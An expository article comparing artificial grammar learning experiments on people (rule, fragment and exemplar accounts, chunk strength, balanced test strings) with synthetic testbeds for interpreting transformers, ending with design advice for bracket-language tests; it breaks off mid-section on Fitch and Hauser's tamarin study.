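# What artificial grammar learning research teaches about synthetic testbeds for neural network interpretability

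## What are artificial grammar experiments and synthetic interpretability testbeds?

In an artificial grammar learning experiment, people study strings of letters that follow invented rules and then judge whether new strings follow the same rules. Psychologists have run such experiments since the late 1950s, at first to find out how children learn a language and later to study learning that people cannot put into words. In research on artificial neural networks, a synthetic testbed is an artificial task, network or data set with a known structure. Interpretability researchers, who study what neural networks learn and how they compute their outputs, use testbeds to check their methods, because a method that misses a structure built in on purpose is unlikely to find one that nobody has seen.

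The two literatures developed separately, and few publications compare them, but they share a basic design. A researcher writes a grammar, generates examples from it, gives them to a learner and then tries to establish what the learner has picked up from them. Experiments have not settled how far lessons about human volunteers hold for computer programs.

### Grammars as machines

"Grammar" has a narrow technical meaning in both fields. *Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory* (Fitch and Friederici, 2012) explains that, in formal language theory, an alphabet is a finite set of symbols, a string is a finite sequence of those symbols, and a language is any set of strings. The strings need not mean anything. A grammar is a finite set of rules that determines which strings belong to the language.

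The simplest kind of grammar in common use is a finite-state grammar, a diagram of states joined by labelled arrows. To make a string, one follows arrows from the entry state to an exit, writing down the letter on each. The current state is the only memory, so a finite-state grammar cannot count without an upper limit. For example, it cannot produce all and only the strings in which some number of As precedes the same number of Bs (AB, AABB, AAABBB and so on).

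A context-free grammar has rules that expand symbols into sequences of symbols, so one phrase can sit inside another. A machine that recognises such strings needs a stack, a form of memory that gives access only to the most recent item. Fitch and Friederici compare it to the trays in a cafeteria. The standard small example of a context-free language is the Dyck language, the set of balanced bracket strings. With two types of bracket, ([]) is legal and ([)] is not.

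### From Project Grammarama to Reber

Most of the classic experiments on people used finite-state grammars, beginning with Project Grammarama, which the psychologist George Miller started in the late 1950s, hoping to learn how infants acquire language. *Learnable Artificial Grammar Rules Are Only Learned Explicitly* (Johnson, 2006) describes Miller's 1958 experiment. Miller took 18 strings of up to seven letters from a finite-state grammar over the letters N, S, X and G, and used a table of random numbers to make 18 more from the same letters. He split each set into two lists of nine. Participants saw one string from a list every five seconds, then wrote down as many as they could remember. They did this ten times with each list before starting another. They did not know about any rules. After ten trials, people who had started with a grammatical list recalled 8.9 strings on average, compared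 with 3.79 for those who had started with a random list.

This result is surprising because similar items usually interfere with one another in memory, and the grammatical strings resembled each other more than the random ones did. Miller concluded that people must have been regrouping and recoding the strings. One list, for example, contained NNSG, NNSXG, NNXSXG, NNXXSG, NNXXSXG and NNXXXSG. Anyone who notices that these all start with NN, end with G and have an S somewhere between needs to remember only how many Xs come before the S and how many come after: 00, 01, 11, 20, 21, 30. This code is a shortcut that happens to fit these strings, not the grammar itself, and a person could use it perfectly without knowing anything about the diagram Miller had drawn.

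Miller soon lost faith in the connection with infants. His participants were adults who already spoke a language. They read the strings instead of hearing them, the strings had no meaning or use, and the task took an hour or two, whereas a child takes years to learn a language.

Arthur Reber kept the materials but changed the task. In his 1967 experiment, participants memorised letter strings from a finite-state grammar without knowing that the strings followed rules. Reber then told them that there were rules, but not what they were, and asked them to judge which new strings obeyed them. They did better than chance but could not state the rules. Reber called this "implicit learning" and concluded that people had picked up the abstract structure of the grammar unconsciously. His procedure became the standard one. In later versions, people typically classify around 70 per cent of the strings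 correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing, since half the strings are legal. Reber had also started from an interest in natural language and later dropped it. By 1993, as Johnson reports, he was describing the artificial language as a "convenient forum for examining implicit cognitive processes".

Reber's participants saw only legal strings during training, and Levelt (2019), in *On Empirical Methodology, Constraints, and Hierarchy in Artificial Grammar Learning*, observes that experiments on people have hardly ever added illegal strings marked as such. This matters because E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that legal examples alone guarantee learning only for finite languages. Guaranteed learning of finite-state or context-free languages also requires labeled illegal strings. Gold's theorem concerns whole classes of languages, so it does not rule out a person learning a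 particular grammar from legal examples alone. But a finite list of legal strings always fits more than one grammar, and the learner cannot tell from the list alone which one the experimenter intended.

### The Reber and Allen strings

Reber and Allen used a grammar in 1978 that at least four later studies reused, often with different letters. *Transfer in Artificial Grammar Learning* (Redington and Chater, 1996) prints the full set of strings, with 20 for training and 50 for testing, of which 25 are legal and 25 are illegal. A diagram with six states produces every legal string in the set and none of the illegal ones.

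| State | Arrows leading out | Can a string end here? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (entry) | M to state 1; V to state 2 | No |
| 1 | S back to state 1; V to state 3 | No |
| 2 | X to state 1; X to state 4 | No |
| 3 | R to state 2; S to state 5 | Yes |
| 4 | R back to state 4; M to state 5 | Yes |
| 5 | None | Yes |

The path for MSV follows the M arrow to state 1, goes once round the S loop, then follows the V arrow to state 3 and stops. The path for MSSVS goes round the loop twice and leaves state 3 by the S arrow. VXVS and VXM both begin with VX, but their paths split at state 2, where two arrows are labelled X. The path for VXVS follows the one to state 1, and the path for VXM follows the one to state 4.

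The illegal string SSVS fails at its first letter because no S arrow leaves the entry state, and MSRV fails at its third because no R arrow leaves state 1. The pair SR in MSRV occurs in none of the training strings, so a person could reject MSRV just because that pair looks unfamiliar. SSVS has no unfamiliar pairs, since it is the training string MSSVS without its first letter, so to reject it a person has to know something about how strings begin.

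The loops make the language infinite, but the experiment uses only strings of three to six letters. Counting paths through the diagram gives 41 legal strings of these lengths, and the set includes all of them except VXVRXM. Participants saw about half of these 41 strings during training, and five of the 25 legal test strings were ones they had already studied.

### Three accounts of what people learn

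Redington and Chater group explanations of people's success into three accounts. In the rule account, which Reber defended, people learn the grammar's abstract structure in a form that does not depend on the particular letters. In the fragment account, which Perruchet and Pacteau (1990) proposed in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, people remember sequences of two or three adjacent letters and reject strings that contain unfamiliar ones. In the exemplar account, people store whole training strings more or less as they saw them and accept a new string if it is similar enough to a stored one.

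The word "abstract" causes some confusion in this debate. Somebody who has noticed that SV is a common pair has already abstracted over many strings, and nobody denies that people do this. The dispute is over whether people also learn something that does not depend on the particular letters at all, and so would still apply if the experimenter replaced every M with a B.

The test string MSSV, which is not in the training list, shows why the dispute has been hard to settle. A person who had learned the diagram would accept it, because the path M, S, S, V ends at state 3. A person who had learned only fragments would also accept it, because MS, SS and SV are all common in the training strings. So would a person who remembered whole strings, because MSV and MSSVS are each one letter away. A correct answer on MSSV therefore doesn't favor any of the three explanations. Telling them apart requires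 strings that these three people would judge differently, and psychologists took some decades to work out how to build them.

### Transformers and the tools for examining them

The learner in a synthetic testbed is usually a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single symbols, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A series of layers then revises these lists. In each layer, a step called attention moves information between positions, so the list for one bracket can include information about an earlier bracket. A second step transforms the list at each position separately. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every token that might come next.

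Training feeds the model sequences and adjusts its weights, the numbers that govern all these steps, to give the actual next token a higher probability. Like Reber's participants, a transformer trained this way on a formal language normally sees only legal strings.

The lists of numbers inside the network are its activations, or internal activity. Researchers can inspect every number, but they learn little from thousands of unlabelled numbers alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main tools that interpretability researchers use to make sense of them.

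A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that a researcher trains to read some property from the network's activations. If a probe can predict from the activations at each position how many brackets are still open, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it.

Activation patching addresses that question by interfering with the computation. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, say one that calls for a round closing bracket and one that calls for a square one, and copies part of the internal activity from one run into the other. If the prediction changes, that part affects the choice of bracket.

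A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out a particular task. Barez and colleagues warn that a circuit may cover only part of the computation behind a behaviour, and that it can be hard to show that the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour or is the only one that fits.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller model that learns to rewrite the network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns each list of activations into a new, usually longer list in which most entries are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the original list from the few nonzero entries. Researchers hope that each entry, or latent, will stand for something a person can name, such as "this word is an adjective".

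### Four kinds of testbed

To test whether such tools work, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. They have built these cases in four ways, which differ in how much of the answer the researcher determines.

The approach closest to Reber's is to train a network on a formal language and then examine it. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small two-layer transformers on three context-free grammars: a Dyck language with two types of bracket, arithmetic expressions in which each operator comes before its operands, and a simple fragment of English. More than 99 per cent of the strings the trained models produced were grammatical. Menon and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations between the two layers and looked for latents that matched variables in the grammar, such as bracket depth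 or part of speech. In this kind of testbed, the researcher fully controls the data but does not control the network's mechanism.

A compiled network removes that uncertainty. The researcher writes a short program, for example one that counts open brackets, and a compiler translates it directly into the weights of a transformer, without any training. The network therefore has a ground-truth mechanism, meaning a computation it is known to carry out because someone built it to do so. However, compiled weights may look quite unlike trained weights, so a tool that succeeds on a compiled network could still fail on a trained one.

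An intermediate approach is to train a network to implement a circuit that the researcher has chosen in advance. The researcher penalises the network during training whenever its internal parts do not behave as the circuit requires. If training succeeds, the network has the chosen mechanism and more natural weights.

The last kind of testbed uses artificial activations instead of a real network's. The researcher invents a set of features, each one a direction in a space of numbers, and makes each activation by adding a few of them together at random strengths. A sparse autoencoder trained on these sums should recover the planted features, and the researcher can directly compare the features it finds with the planted ones. However, this test assumes that activations are sums of a few features. Sparse autoencoders make the same assumption, so the test cannot show whether it holds for a real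 network.

Only the first kind has a proper counterpart in psychology, because nobody can compile a grammar into a person. The nearest thing is to tell people the rules before they start, as Johnson did with one group of participants. Even then, the experimenter cannot be sure that they apply the rules rather than fall back on what looks familiar.

### Knowing the grammar without knowing the learner

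Levelt says the core theoretical issue in the human experiments is still the question "What is learned in grammar learning?" Barez and colleagues say nearly the same of neural networks: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". In both fields the experimenter wrote the generating grammar and can tell whether any string is legal. But the experimenter cannot tell from correct answers alone how the learner reached them, because, as with MSSV, different kinds of stored knowledge can lead to the same answers.

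Interpretability researchers can read and change every number in a transformer, whereas psychologists have to infer what a person stored from yes-or-no judgements and often incomplete reports. This is a real advantage, but the results of Menon and colleagues suggest that it does not remove the problem. In the arithmetic language, a model has to keep track of how many more expressions it must write to complete the string. Menon and colleagues found a latent that was active exactly when one more was needed, as somebody who knew the grammar would hope. They then set that latent to its largest value, to zero and to the negative of its largest value, and let the model carry on writing. In the examples they give, the model needed four, one, two and eight more expressions, and it wrote exactly that many at every setting. The model was evidently keeping count, but this latent did not control the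 count.

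## Do people learn the rules or fragments of the strings?

Reber inferred that people had abstracted the grammar because they scored above chance, and that they had done so unconsciously because they could not state the rules. Neither inference is safe. People can score above chance by using any feature that correlates with legality in the test strings, and if they relied on something other than the rules, they will have no rules to report. Perruchet and Pacteau made the second point in *Synthetic grammar learning*. A researcher who asks only about the rules may conclude that the learning was unconscious, even though people could have described what they were using.

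One of Reber's results did seem to show that people had learned the grammar itself and not something simpler. In 1977 he and Lewis had people study some of the strings that a grammar can produce, then rearrange scrambled letters into new legal strings. The frequency of letter pairs in people's solutions had almost no correlation (.04) with their frequency in the strings people had studied, but a strong one (.72) with their frequency in the full set of strings from the grammar.

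Perruchet and Pacteau offered more mundane explanations. Pair frequencies varied only about a ninth as much in the studied strings as in the full set, which made a high correlation with the studied frequencies hard to get. Reber and Lewis had also made the scrambled strings from the legal strings they left out of the study list, so the letters people were given steered them towards the pairs that were scarce in that list. Several of those pairs were doubles such as VV, XX and TT, which are easy to remember. Perruchet and Pacteau knew of no attempt to repeat the experiment.

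### Remembered strings and personal rules

Lee Brooks proposed the exemplar account in 1978: people can judge new strings by analogy with remembered ones, without having to analyse the strings during training or afterwards. Several researchers tested this with strings whose legality and similarity to a training string varied independently, and found that both affected people's judgements. Perruchet and Pacteau considered this support qualified, because analogy could explain overall performance only when the training favoured memory for individual strings, for instance by repeating a few of them many times. Under the usual conditions, it left a substantial part of people's success unexplained.

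Dulany, Carlson and Dewey (1984), in *A case of syntactical learning and judgment*, challenged the claim that people's knowledge of the grammar is unconscious. Fifty undergraduates studied strings from a finite-state grammar, and 15 more served as controls. As they judged the test strings, they underlined the part that made a string legal or crossed out the part that made it illegal. Dulany and colleagues treated each mark as a small conscious rule, or "microrule", such as "this pair is wrong". Many of the microrules were imperfect and each covered only some of the strings, but together they predicted people's judgements, with no significant remainder to be explained by unconscious knowledge of the grammar.

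Reber, Allen and Regan criticised the method. Dulany, Carlson and Dewey rejected the criticism in *On Consciousness in Syntactic Learning and Judgment* (1985) and defended assessing knowledge at the moment of judgment rather than through recall. But someone who rejects a string on a vague feeling still has to cross something out, so the mark may be a reason they found after deciding. The marks are also hard to interpret. In Perruchet and Pacteau's example, a person who crosses out the T in MVRTR might believe that T is never allowed, that it is not allowed in fourth place, that RT is a bad pair, or that RT is bad only in this context. Dulany and colleagues had good evidence that people could report some knowledge about parts of strings, but not of which parts they knew about.

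### Studying pairs instead of strings

Perruchet and Pacteau suspected that people mostly learn pairs of letters, along with some of how strings begin and end. They tested this in three experiments with 264 first-year psychology students in total, using the Reber and Allen grammar with T in place of S.

In the first experiment, 59 students studied 20 legal strings for ten minutes. Half were told to memorise them and half to look for rules. Another 30 students instead studied a list of 51 letter pairs, in which each pair appeared in about the same proportion as in the strings. For example, XV made up 6 of the 82 pairs in the strings, so it appeared four times in the list. Everybody then judged the same 50 test strings twice.

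The students who had studied whole strings were right 63.3 per cent of the time when told to memorise them and 60.2 per cent when told to search for rules, which was not a significant difference. The students who had studied pairs scored 57.2 per cent, which was better than chance but reliably worse than the others. However, 16 of the 100 judgements concerned strings with an illegal first letter, and a list of separate pairs doesn't show which letters can come first. With those strings removed, the students who had studied pairs, and so could not have learned the grammar, did as well as those who had supposedly learned it from whole strings (61.0 per cent against 59.3 per cent).

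This is strong evidence that pairs are enough to produce the usual score, but weaker evidence that people who study whole strings also rely on pairs, since two groups can reach the same average in different ways. The instructions also made the groups' methods differ, because Perruchet and Pacteau told the pair group before the test that half the strings contained only pairs from the list, which is close to telling them how to do the task.

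The test also favored people who relied on letter pairs. Setting aside strings with illegal first letters, someone who knew all the legal pairs would have misjudged only one string, VRRRM. The pair VR is legal in this grammar, but only later in a string, because an initial V leads to state 2, where only X can follow.

So in the second experiment Perruchet and Pacteau made many more strings like VRRRM. All 117 students studied whole strings, but about half, as a baseline, saw the letters in scrambled order. The test had 24 legal strings, 24 with a pair that never occurs in the grammar, such as VMV, and 24 with legal pairs in the wrong place, such as VRX. Every string began and ended with an acceptable letter. Because two-thirds of the strings were illegal, a student who rejected a lot of strings would have looked accurate. Perruchet and Pacteau therefore subtracted the percentage of legal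 strings that students rejected from the percentage of illegal strings that they rejected, which gives guessing a score of zero.

Students trained on legal strings scored 19.6 on strings with impossible pairs and only 7.0 on strings with misplaced pairs, while the baseline groups scored about zero on both. The 7.0 was reliably above the baseline, so the students had learned a little about where pairs belong. Most of this seemed to concern the start of the string, since they scored 14.0 when the misplaced pair came first and 5.5 when it came later. Perruchet and Pacteau called this comparison suggestive at best, because the strings with the misplaced pair first also differed from the others in other ways.

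The third experiment tested whether people know the pairs consciously. Fifty-eight students studied the legal strings and then, instead of judging new ones, rated all 25 possible pairs of the five letters from 1 (certainly not in the strings) to 6 (certainly in them). Pairs that had occurred averaged 4.4 and pairs that had not averaged 3.3. Only three of the pairs that had occurred were rated lower than the highest-rated pair that had not, and those three were the rarest in the study list.

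Perruchet and Pacteau then worked out how each of these students would have scored on the earlier test strings if the student had rejected every string containing a pair they did not recognise. On the first experiment's test, the simulated score was 18.9 on the same measure, against 17.2 for the students who took it. On the second experiment's strings with impossible pairs, the simulated score was 18.5, against an actual score of 19.6.

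### What Reber and Mathews objected to

Reber and Robert Mathews both published replies in 1990. Reber complained that showing people all the strings at once in a booklet encourages them to test hypotheses, whereas experimenters more typically show one string at a time. He also thought the simulation had been rigged, because the experimenters had chosen the rating below which a pair counted as unrecognised.

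Perruchet and Pacteau (1991), in *Implicit Acquisition of Abstract Knowledge About Artificial Grammar*, answered that Reber himself had used simultaneous presentation in studies that he took to show implicit learning. Dulany and colleagues had compared the two procedures directly and found no significant difference. Perruchet and Pacteau had chosen the cutoff so that the simulated students would reject about as many strings as the real ones did, which does not determine whether they reject the right ones.

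Mathews did not dispute the result but doubted how far it generalised. He argued that people acquire richer and more abstract knowledge when the grammar is more complex and they study for longer, and that other tests can reveal this knowledge. He counted a rule as abstract if it applies to more than one possible string. By that definition, "a legal string may begin with MSV" is abstract, since many strings begin that way.

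Perruchet and Pacteau thought this definition was too broad. Even after weeks of training, people had mostly learned which pairs and triples were valid and where in the string they occurred. Calling this abstraction would require showing that people first took in whole strings and then extracted the parts. Their knowledge of fragments might instead reflect a failure to combine the parts into whole strings. Perruchet and Pacteau accepted that people who still succeed after the letters change must abstract something, but suspected that this abstraction happens during the test.

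Perruchet and Pacteau also questioned what "unconscious" learning meant in these experiments. Researchers assumed that people told to memorise strings would not look for rules. But noticing a rule, for instance that doubled letters never come at the beginning, is an excellent way to memorise strings of consonants. If memorisers look for rules too, that would explain why they so often score the same as people told to look for them. An obvious test is to give people a second task that uses up their attention during training. Perruchet and Pacteau remarked that in more than 20 years nobody had supported the claim of implicit learning with such an experiment.

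### A model that stores only chunks

Perruchet and Pacteau had shown that pairs could account for people's scores, but had not explained how people come to store some pairs and lose others. In 1990, Emile Servan-Schreiber and John Anderson offered a mechanism in a computer model called competitive chunking. Servan-Schreiber (1990), in *Classification of Dot Patterns with Competitive Chunking*, set out the model's equations and extended it to visual patterns. Boucher and Dienes (2003), in *Two ways of learning associations*, rebuilt it as a network and traced how it handles a string of letters.

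A chunk in this model is a stored unit made by joining two smaller units, with single letters at the bottom. Each chunk has a strength, which depends on how often and how recently the model has used it. Every use adds one unit of strength, and each unit then fades separately. If T₁, T₂ and so on are the times since each use, then

strength = T₁^(−d) + T₂^(−d) + …

where d sets how fast the fading is. Servan-Schreiber and Anderson used d = 0.5 for artificial grammars. A chunk used one time step ago and four time steps ago then has a strength of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

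When the model receives a string, it starts with the separate letters and tries to join neighbours. Take MSVS, and suppose that the model has stored the pairs MS, SV and VS. All three match part of the string, but a matching chunk does not always come to mind. The chance that it does depends on its support, which is the combined strength of the two parts it would join:

probability of retrieval = (1 − e^(−c × support)) / (1 + e^(−c × support))

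With c = 0.5, the value used for grammars, a support of 2 gives a probability of 46 per cent and a support of 4 gives 76 per cent.

The retrieved chunks then compete, and the model uses the strongest. If that is MS, the string becomes (MS)VS. The model can no longer use SV, because its S is already part of MS, but it can still use VS to join the last two letters, giving (MS)(VS). It repeats this process until it retrieves no more chunks. If it had a chunk made of MS and VS, it would finish with the single unit ((MS)(VS)).

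The number of units left at the end, n, determines how familiar the string seems:

familiarity = e^(1 − n)

A string of one unit has a familiarity of 1, a string of two has 0.37 and a string of three has 0.14. The model compares each string's familiarity with that of recent strings and tends to accept it as legal if it is more familiar.

During training, the model can also create a new chunk by joining two units when it finishes a string with two or more left over, and it is more likely to do so when those units are strong. Common pairs therefore grow strong and become parts of larger chunks, while the rest weaken. The model never represents the grammar's states or arrows, or even the fact that two different pairs can lead to the same continuation.

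The model can overestimate how accurate people are. Servan-Schreiber and Anderson fitted their own data well with c = 0.5, but Boucher and Dienes report that in a 1993 study by Dienes, the same setting produced about 80 per cent correct, compared with about 65 per cent for people.

The model predicts that people learn better if their chunks suit the grammar. *The formation of structurally relevant units in artificial grammar learning* (Perruchet, Vinter and colleagues, 2002) uses another finite-state grammar, which generates the strings SVDRT and HFVDX. A person who splits these strings into SV, DRT, HFV and DX can recombine the pieces into SVDX and HFVDRT, which are both new and legal. A person who splits them into SVD, RT, HF and VDX would get HFRT and SVDVDX, which are both illegal. Both people would have stored only fragments, but only the first would appear to know the grammar.

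Servan-Schreiber and Anderson tested this by printing training strings with spaces in them. People judged new strings more accurately when the spaces marked out useful fragments. People who saw no spaces did about as well as those with the useful ones, which suggests that they found similar fragments for themselves. Perruchet and colleagues looked for these fragments more directly by asking 78 students to mark with a slash where they would pause when reading strings aloud, before and after ten minutes of working with the strings. The number of different fragments fell from 38.5 to 35.5 as students began to reuse the same ones. But the fragments averaged 2.8 letters both times, which is hard to reconcile with a model in which practice builds small chunks into larger ones.

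### Chunk strength

To test whether people judge strings by familiar fragments, an experimenter needs to measure how familiar a test string's fragments are. The usual measure is chunk strength, the average number of times each pair and triple of adjacent letters in the test string occurred in the training strings. "Strength" here refers to these counts, not to the decaying quantity in the model.

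A training list might contain four strings: MSV, MSSVS, VXVS and VXM. The pairs MS, SV, VS and VX each occur twice, while SS, XV and XM each occur once. The triples MSV, MSS, SSV, SVS, VXV, XVS and VXM each occur once.

The test string MSVS contains the pairs MS, SV and VS, which each have a count of 2, and the triples MSV and SVS, which each have a count of 1. Its chunk strength is (2 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 1.6. SSVS contains SS, SV, VS, SSV and SVS, so its chunk strength is (1 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 1.4. VXRM has a chunk strength of 0.4, because VX has a count of 2 and its other four fragments have a count of 0. MSRV also has a chunk strength of 0.4, because MS has a count of 2 and the rest have a count of 0.

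In the Reber and Allen grammar, MSVS and VXRM are legal but SSVS and MSRV are not, so the four strings fill a two-by-two table.

| | High chunk strength | Low chunk strength |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | MSVS (1.6) | VXRM (0.4) |
| Illegal | SSVS (1.4) | MSRV (0.4) |

A person who judged by the rules would accept the strings in the top row, and a person who judged by familiar fragments would accept those in the left-hand column. Their judgments would differ only on VXRM and SSVS. Most experiments before the 1990s relied heavily on strings like the other two, MSVS and MSRV, because a legal string is normally made of fragments that occurred in training, and changing a letter to make it illegal normally creates fragments that did not.

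Each of these four strings is also one added or deleted letter away from a training string. Someone who judged strings by their similarity to whole training strings would therefore have little reason to prefer one row or column to the other.

The example is too small to use on real people. The letter R never occurs in the training list, so nobody could learn from these strings that VXRM is legal and MSRV is not. An experiment needs legal strings whose fragments occurred in training, but rarely. SSVS is a poor test item for a different reason: anyone who noticed that every training string begins with M or V could reject it without knowing anything else about the grammar.

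In 1994, Barbara Knowlton and Larry Squire first used chunk strength to re-examine the evidence for the exemplar account. They found that the test strings that resembled particular training strings in the earlier experiments also contained more of the common fragments. When they built strings in which similarity to a training string was no longer correlated with chunk strength, the effect of similarity disappeared. But their legal strings still contained more of the common fragments than their illegal ones, so they could not yet tell whether legality itself mattered.

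### The balanced test

Knowlton and Squire (1996), in *Artificial Grammar Learning Depends on Implicit Acquisition of Both Abstract and Exemplar-Specific Information*, filled in all four cells. They tested 11 patients with amnesia, mostly from alcoholic Korsakoff's disease or damage to the hippocampus, and 18 controls of similar age and education. The patients' conscious memory was very poor. After a delay, they recalled on average none of the 21 segments of a short story, while the controls recalled about five.

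Participants saw each of 23 legal strings for three seconds and had up to three attempts to write it down from memory. They went through the whole set twice. Five minutes later, Knowlton and Squire told them that the strings followed rules and asked them to judge by "gut feeling" whether 32 new strings, eight from each cell, followed the same rules. The average chunk strength was 7.2 for the legal strings and 7.0 for the illegal ones, so a person relying on chunk strength alone would have accepted both equally often.

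| Test strings | Accepted by controls | Accepted by amnesic patients |
|---|---|---|
| Legal, high chunk strength | 64.6% | 61.4% |
| Legal, low chunk strength | 62.5% | 63.7% |
| Illegal, high chunk strength | 54.9% | 56.8% |
| Illegal, low chunk strength | 28.1% | 30.7% |

Both groups accepted more legal strings than illegal ones, and more strings with high chunk strength than with low. Knowlton and Squire concluded that people learn something about both the rules and the fragments.

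Three of the four individual cells are close together, and only the illegal strings with low chunk strength stand apart. Chunk strength made no real difference to legal strings, and legality made only a modest difference to strings with high chunk strength. People seem to have accepted a string unless it was both illegal and made of unfamiliar parts. This does not look like the sum of two independent kinds of knowledge. Knowlton and Squire took this as evidence that the rules dominate, but allowed that chunk strength might matter more if the gap between high and low chunk strength were larger than in their strings.

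They also checked whether the kind of error mattered. Some of the illegal strings contained fragments the grammar never produces, while others contained legal fragments in the wrong place. Among strings with high chunk strength, controls accepted 60.0 per cent of those with misplaced fragments and 42.6 per cent of those with impossible fragments. Among strings with low chunk strength, the figures were 41.7 and 25.0 per cent. Chunk strength and the kind of error therefore had separate effects on acceptance.

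When chunk strength was high, people accepted 60.0 per cent of strings with misplaced fragments and 64.6 per cent of legal strings. They barely noticed when common fragments were in the wrong place, much as Perruchet and Pacteau had found. But when chunk strength was low, they accepted only 41.7 per cent of strings with misplaced fragments, compared with 62.5 per cent of legal strings. Neither impossible fragments nor average chunk strength explains that gap. There were only a few strings of each kind, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

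The patients' results also test the other half of Reber's claim. The patients judged strings about as accurately as the controls did, and their judgements followed the same pattern. In a second experiment, Knowlton and Squire showed nine of the patients and 12 new controls a set of training strings, then asked them which of 46 letter pairs and triples had occurred in it. Controls were right 67.4 per cent of the time, while patients were only marginally above chance, at 57.7 per cent. If people judged strings by consciously remembering the fragments, the patients should have been worse than the controls at judging strings too.

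Perruchet and Pacteau had argued that people use fragments and that they know the fragments consciously. The patients' results undermine only the second claim. The recognition test showed that students had enough conscious knowledge to produce their scores, but the patients' results suggest that people can do without it. Both results are compatible with people judging by fragments. If they do, Reber was right that the learning can be unconscious but wrong about what people learn. Even a recognition test may not measure conscious memory alone, since Perruchet and Pacteau had conceded in 1990 that a pair may seem familiar merely because it is easier to read the second time.

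### What remained after balancing

Knowlton and Squire acknowledged that the effect of legality in their first experiment did not prove that people had learned rules. People might have learned runs of more than three letters, or noticed some groups of letters more than others. Either could have made legal strings more familiar in a way that chunk strength does not measure. Knowlton and Squire gave more weight to their third experiment, in which both groups still did better than chance after the letters changed.

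In 1997 Thierry Meulemans and Martial Van der Linden found that chunk strength left part of people's performance unexplained, particularly after long training. According to Boucher and Dienes, Johnstone and Shanks re-examined that study in 1999 and found that the rest could be explained if people had learned which positions in the string each triple may occupy. For those strings, this amounted to knowing runs of four letters. The effect of legality that had remained after one round of balancing therefore disappeared when Johnstone and Shanks considered slightly larger fragments.

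Annette Kinder and Anja Assmann argued in 2000 that there was no evidence that people acquire rules in these experiments. Randall Jamieson and Douglas Mewhort revived the exemplar account in 2009. They showed that a model that stores every training string whole, and rates a new string by its overall similarity to all of them, could reproduce people's scores in several classic experiments. Such a model is hard to distinguish from a fragment account by behaviour alone, because a string made of common fragments resembles many stored strings a little, and those small similarities can add up to as much as a strong resemblance to one string.

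Pothos (2007), in *Theories of artificial grammar learning*, reviewed five decades of research and found no satisfactory consensus among the theories. He proposed reserving the word "rule" for knowledge that does not depend on frequency, distinguishing it from similarity to particular items and from knowledge of what occurs together. This is stricter than Mathews's definition, under which a common three-letter opening could count as a rule.

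People can learn more about sequences than the fragment account covers. Wu, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Two types of motifs enhance human recall and generalization of long sequences*, had people memorise sequences of 12 colours, shown in groups of four. In one experiment, some participants practised on groups that shared a pattern, such as one colour, then a second colour twice, then the first again. They later recalled new sequences with the same pattern better than a control group did, which memory for chunks of particular colours cannot explain. People can evidently learn abstract patterns when it helps them. But these participants had many trials with a pattern that made the sequences much easier to remember, and they had to recall sequences rather than judge them, so the result does not show that Reber's participants learned abstract patterns after a few minutes with a list of consonant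 strings.

### Balanced strings for a network

Training a transformer on an artificial grammar and then testing it on new strings introduces the same confound. Most new strings from the grammar will be like MSVS, and most legal strings with a random change will be like MSRV. A network can tell the two apart by detecting unfamiliar fragments, so a high score is not evidence that it has learned the rules. The balanced design also requires legal strings made of rare fragments and illegal strings made of common ones.

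It is easy to make this mistake with bracket strings. The standard example of an illegal string with two types of bracket is ([)], but a network could reject it just because it contains the pair [), which never occurs in a balanced string. The string ([[])] is a better choice. It is illegal because the round bracket closes while a square bracket inside it is still open. But every pair and triple in it occurs in some balanced string, it starts with an opening bracket and ends with a closing one, and it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets of each type. A network that used only pairs, triples and counts would have no basis for rejecting it, although one that had stored runs of four could still do so, since [[]) never occurs in a balanced string.

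The experimenter should count the fragments in the network's training data rather than infer them from the grammar. Reber and Lewis's study shows how far a sample of strings can differ from the full set. Counting is easy with a network because the experimenter has the entire training set. Finding legal strings with low chunk strength is harder, because almost every short legal fragment will be common after millions of training strings. One solution is to make some legal fragments rare on purpose, but not absent. If they were absent, the network would have to guess, like a person who has never seen an R and is asked about VXRM.

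Balancing only pairs and triples of letters was reasonable when the learners were people who had spent ten minutes with a booklet. A transformer can use every earlier position in the string and trains for far longer, so it could store much longer runs, together with where they occur. An experimenter who balances only pairs and triples is likely to find, as Meulemans and Van der Linden did, that an apparent effect of legality is really an effect of four-letter runs. Not every fragment length can be balanced, because a long enough fragment is the whole string, and no string is both legal and illegal. The practical course is to decide beforehand which fragment lengths and positions the network might plausibly use, and to balance those. If legality still has an effect, that is evidence against explanations based on the balanced fragments, but not against those the experimenter left out.

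Researchers should also report the results for each cell separately. Knowlton and Squire's controls were right about 61 per cent of the time overall, an ordinary score for this kind of experiment. Readers couldn't tell from that score that the controls accepted most of the illegal strings with high chunk strength.

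## How can the choice of test items mislead the experimenter?

Balancing chunk strength removes only one of many ways to tell legal strings from illegal ones without knowing the grammar. A learner might still use a surface cue such as a string's length, its first letter or the number of times it switches from one kind of sound to another. Even a test without surface cues can mislead if every learner is tested on the same few strings, because the result may hold for those strings but not for the grammar as a whole.

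Surface cues have caused particular trouble in the debate over whether animals can learn nested structure, which many linguists consider essential to human language. Most experiments on this question use AⁿBⁿ, the language of AB, AABB, AAABBB and so on, because no finite-state grammar can generate it.

### One change of voice

Fitch and Hauser (2004) compared cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys, with university students. Every A was one of eight syllables in a woman's voice, and every B was one of eight in a man's voice. One grammar alternated the voices, giving ABAB and ABABAB. The other was AⁿBⁿ, giving AABB and AAABBB.

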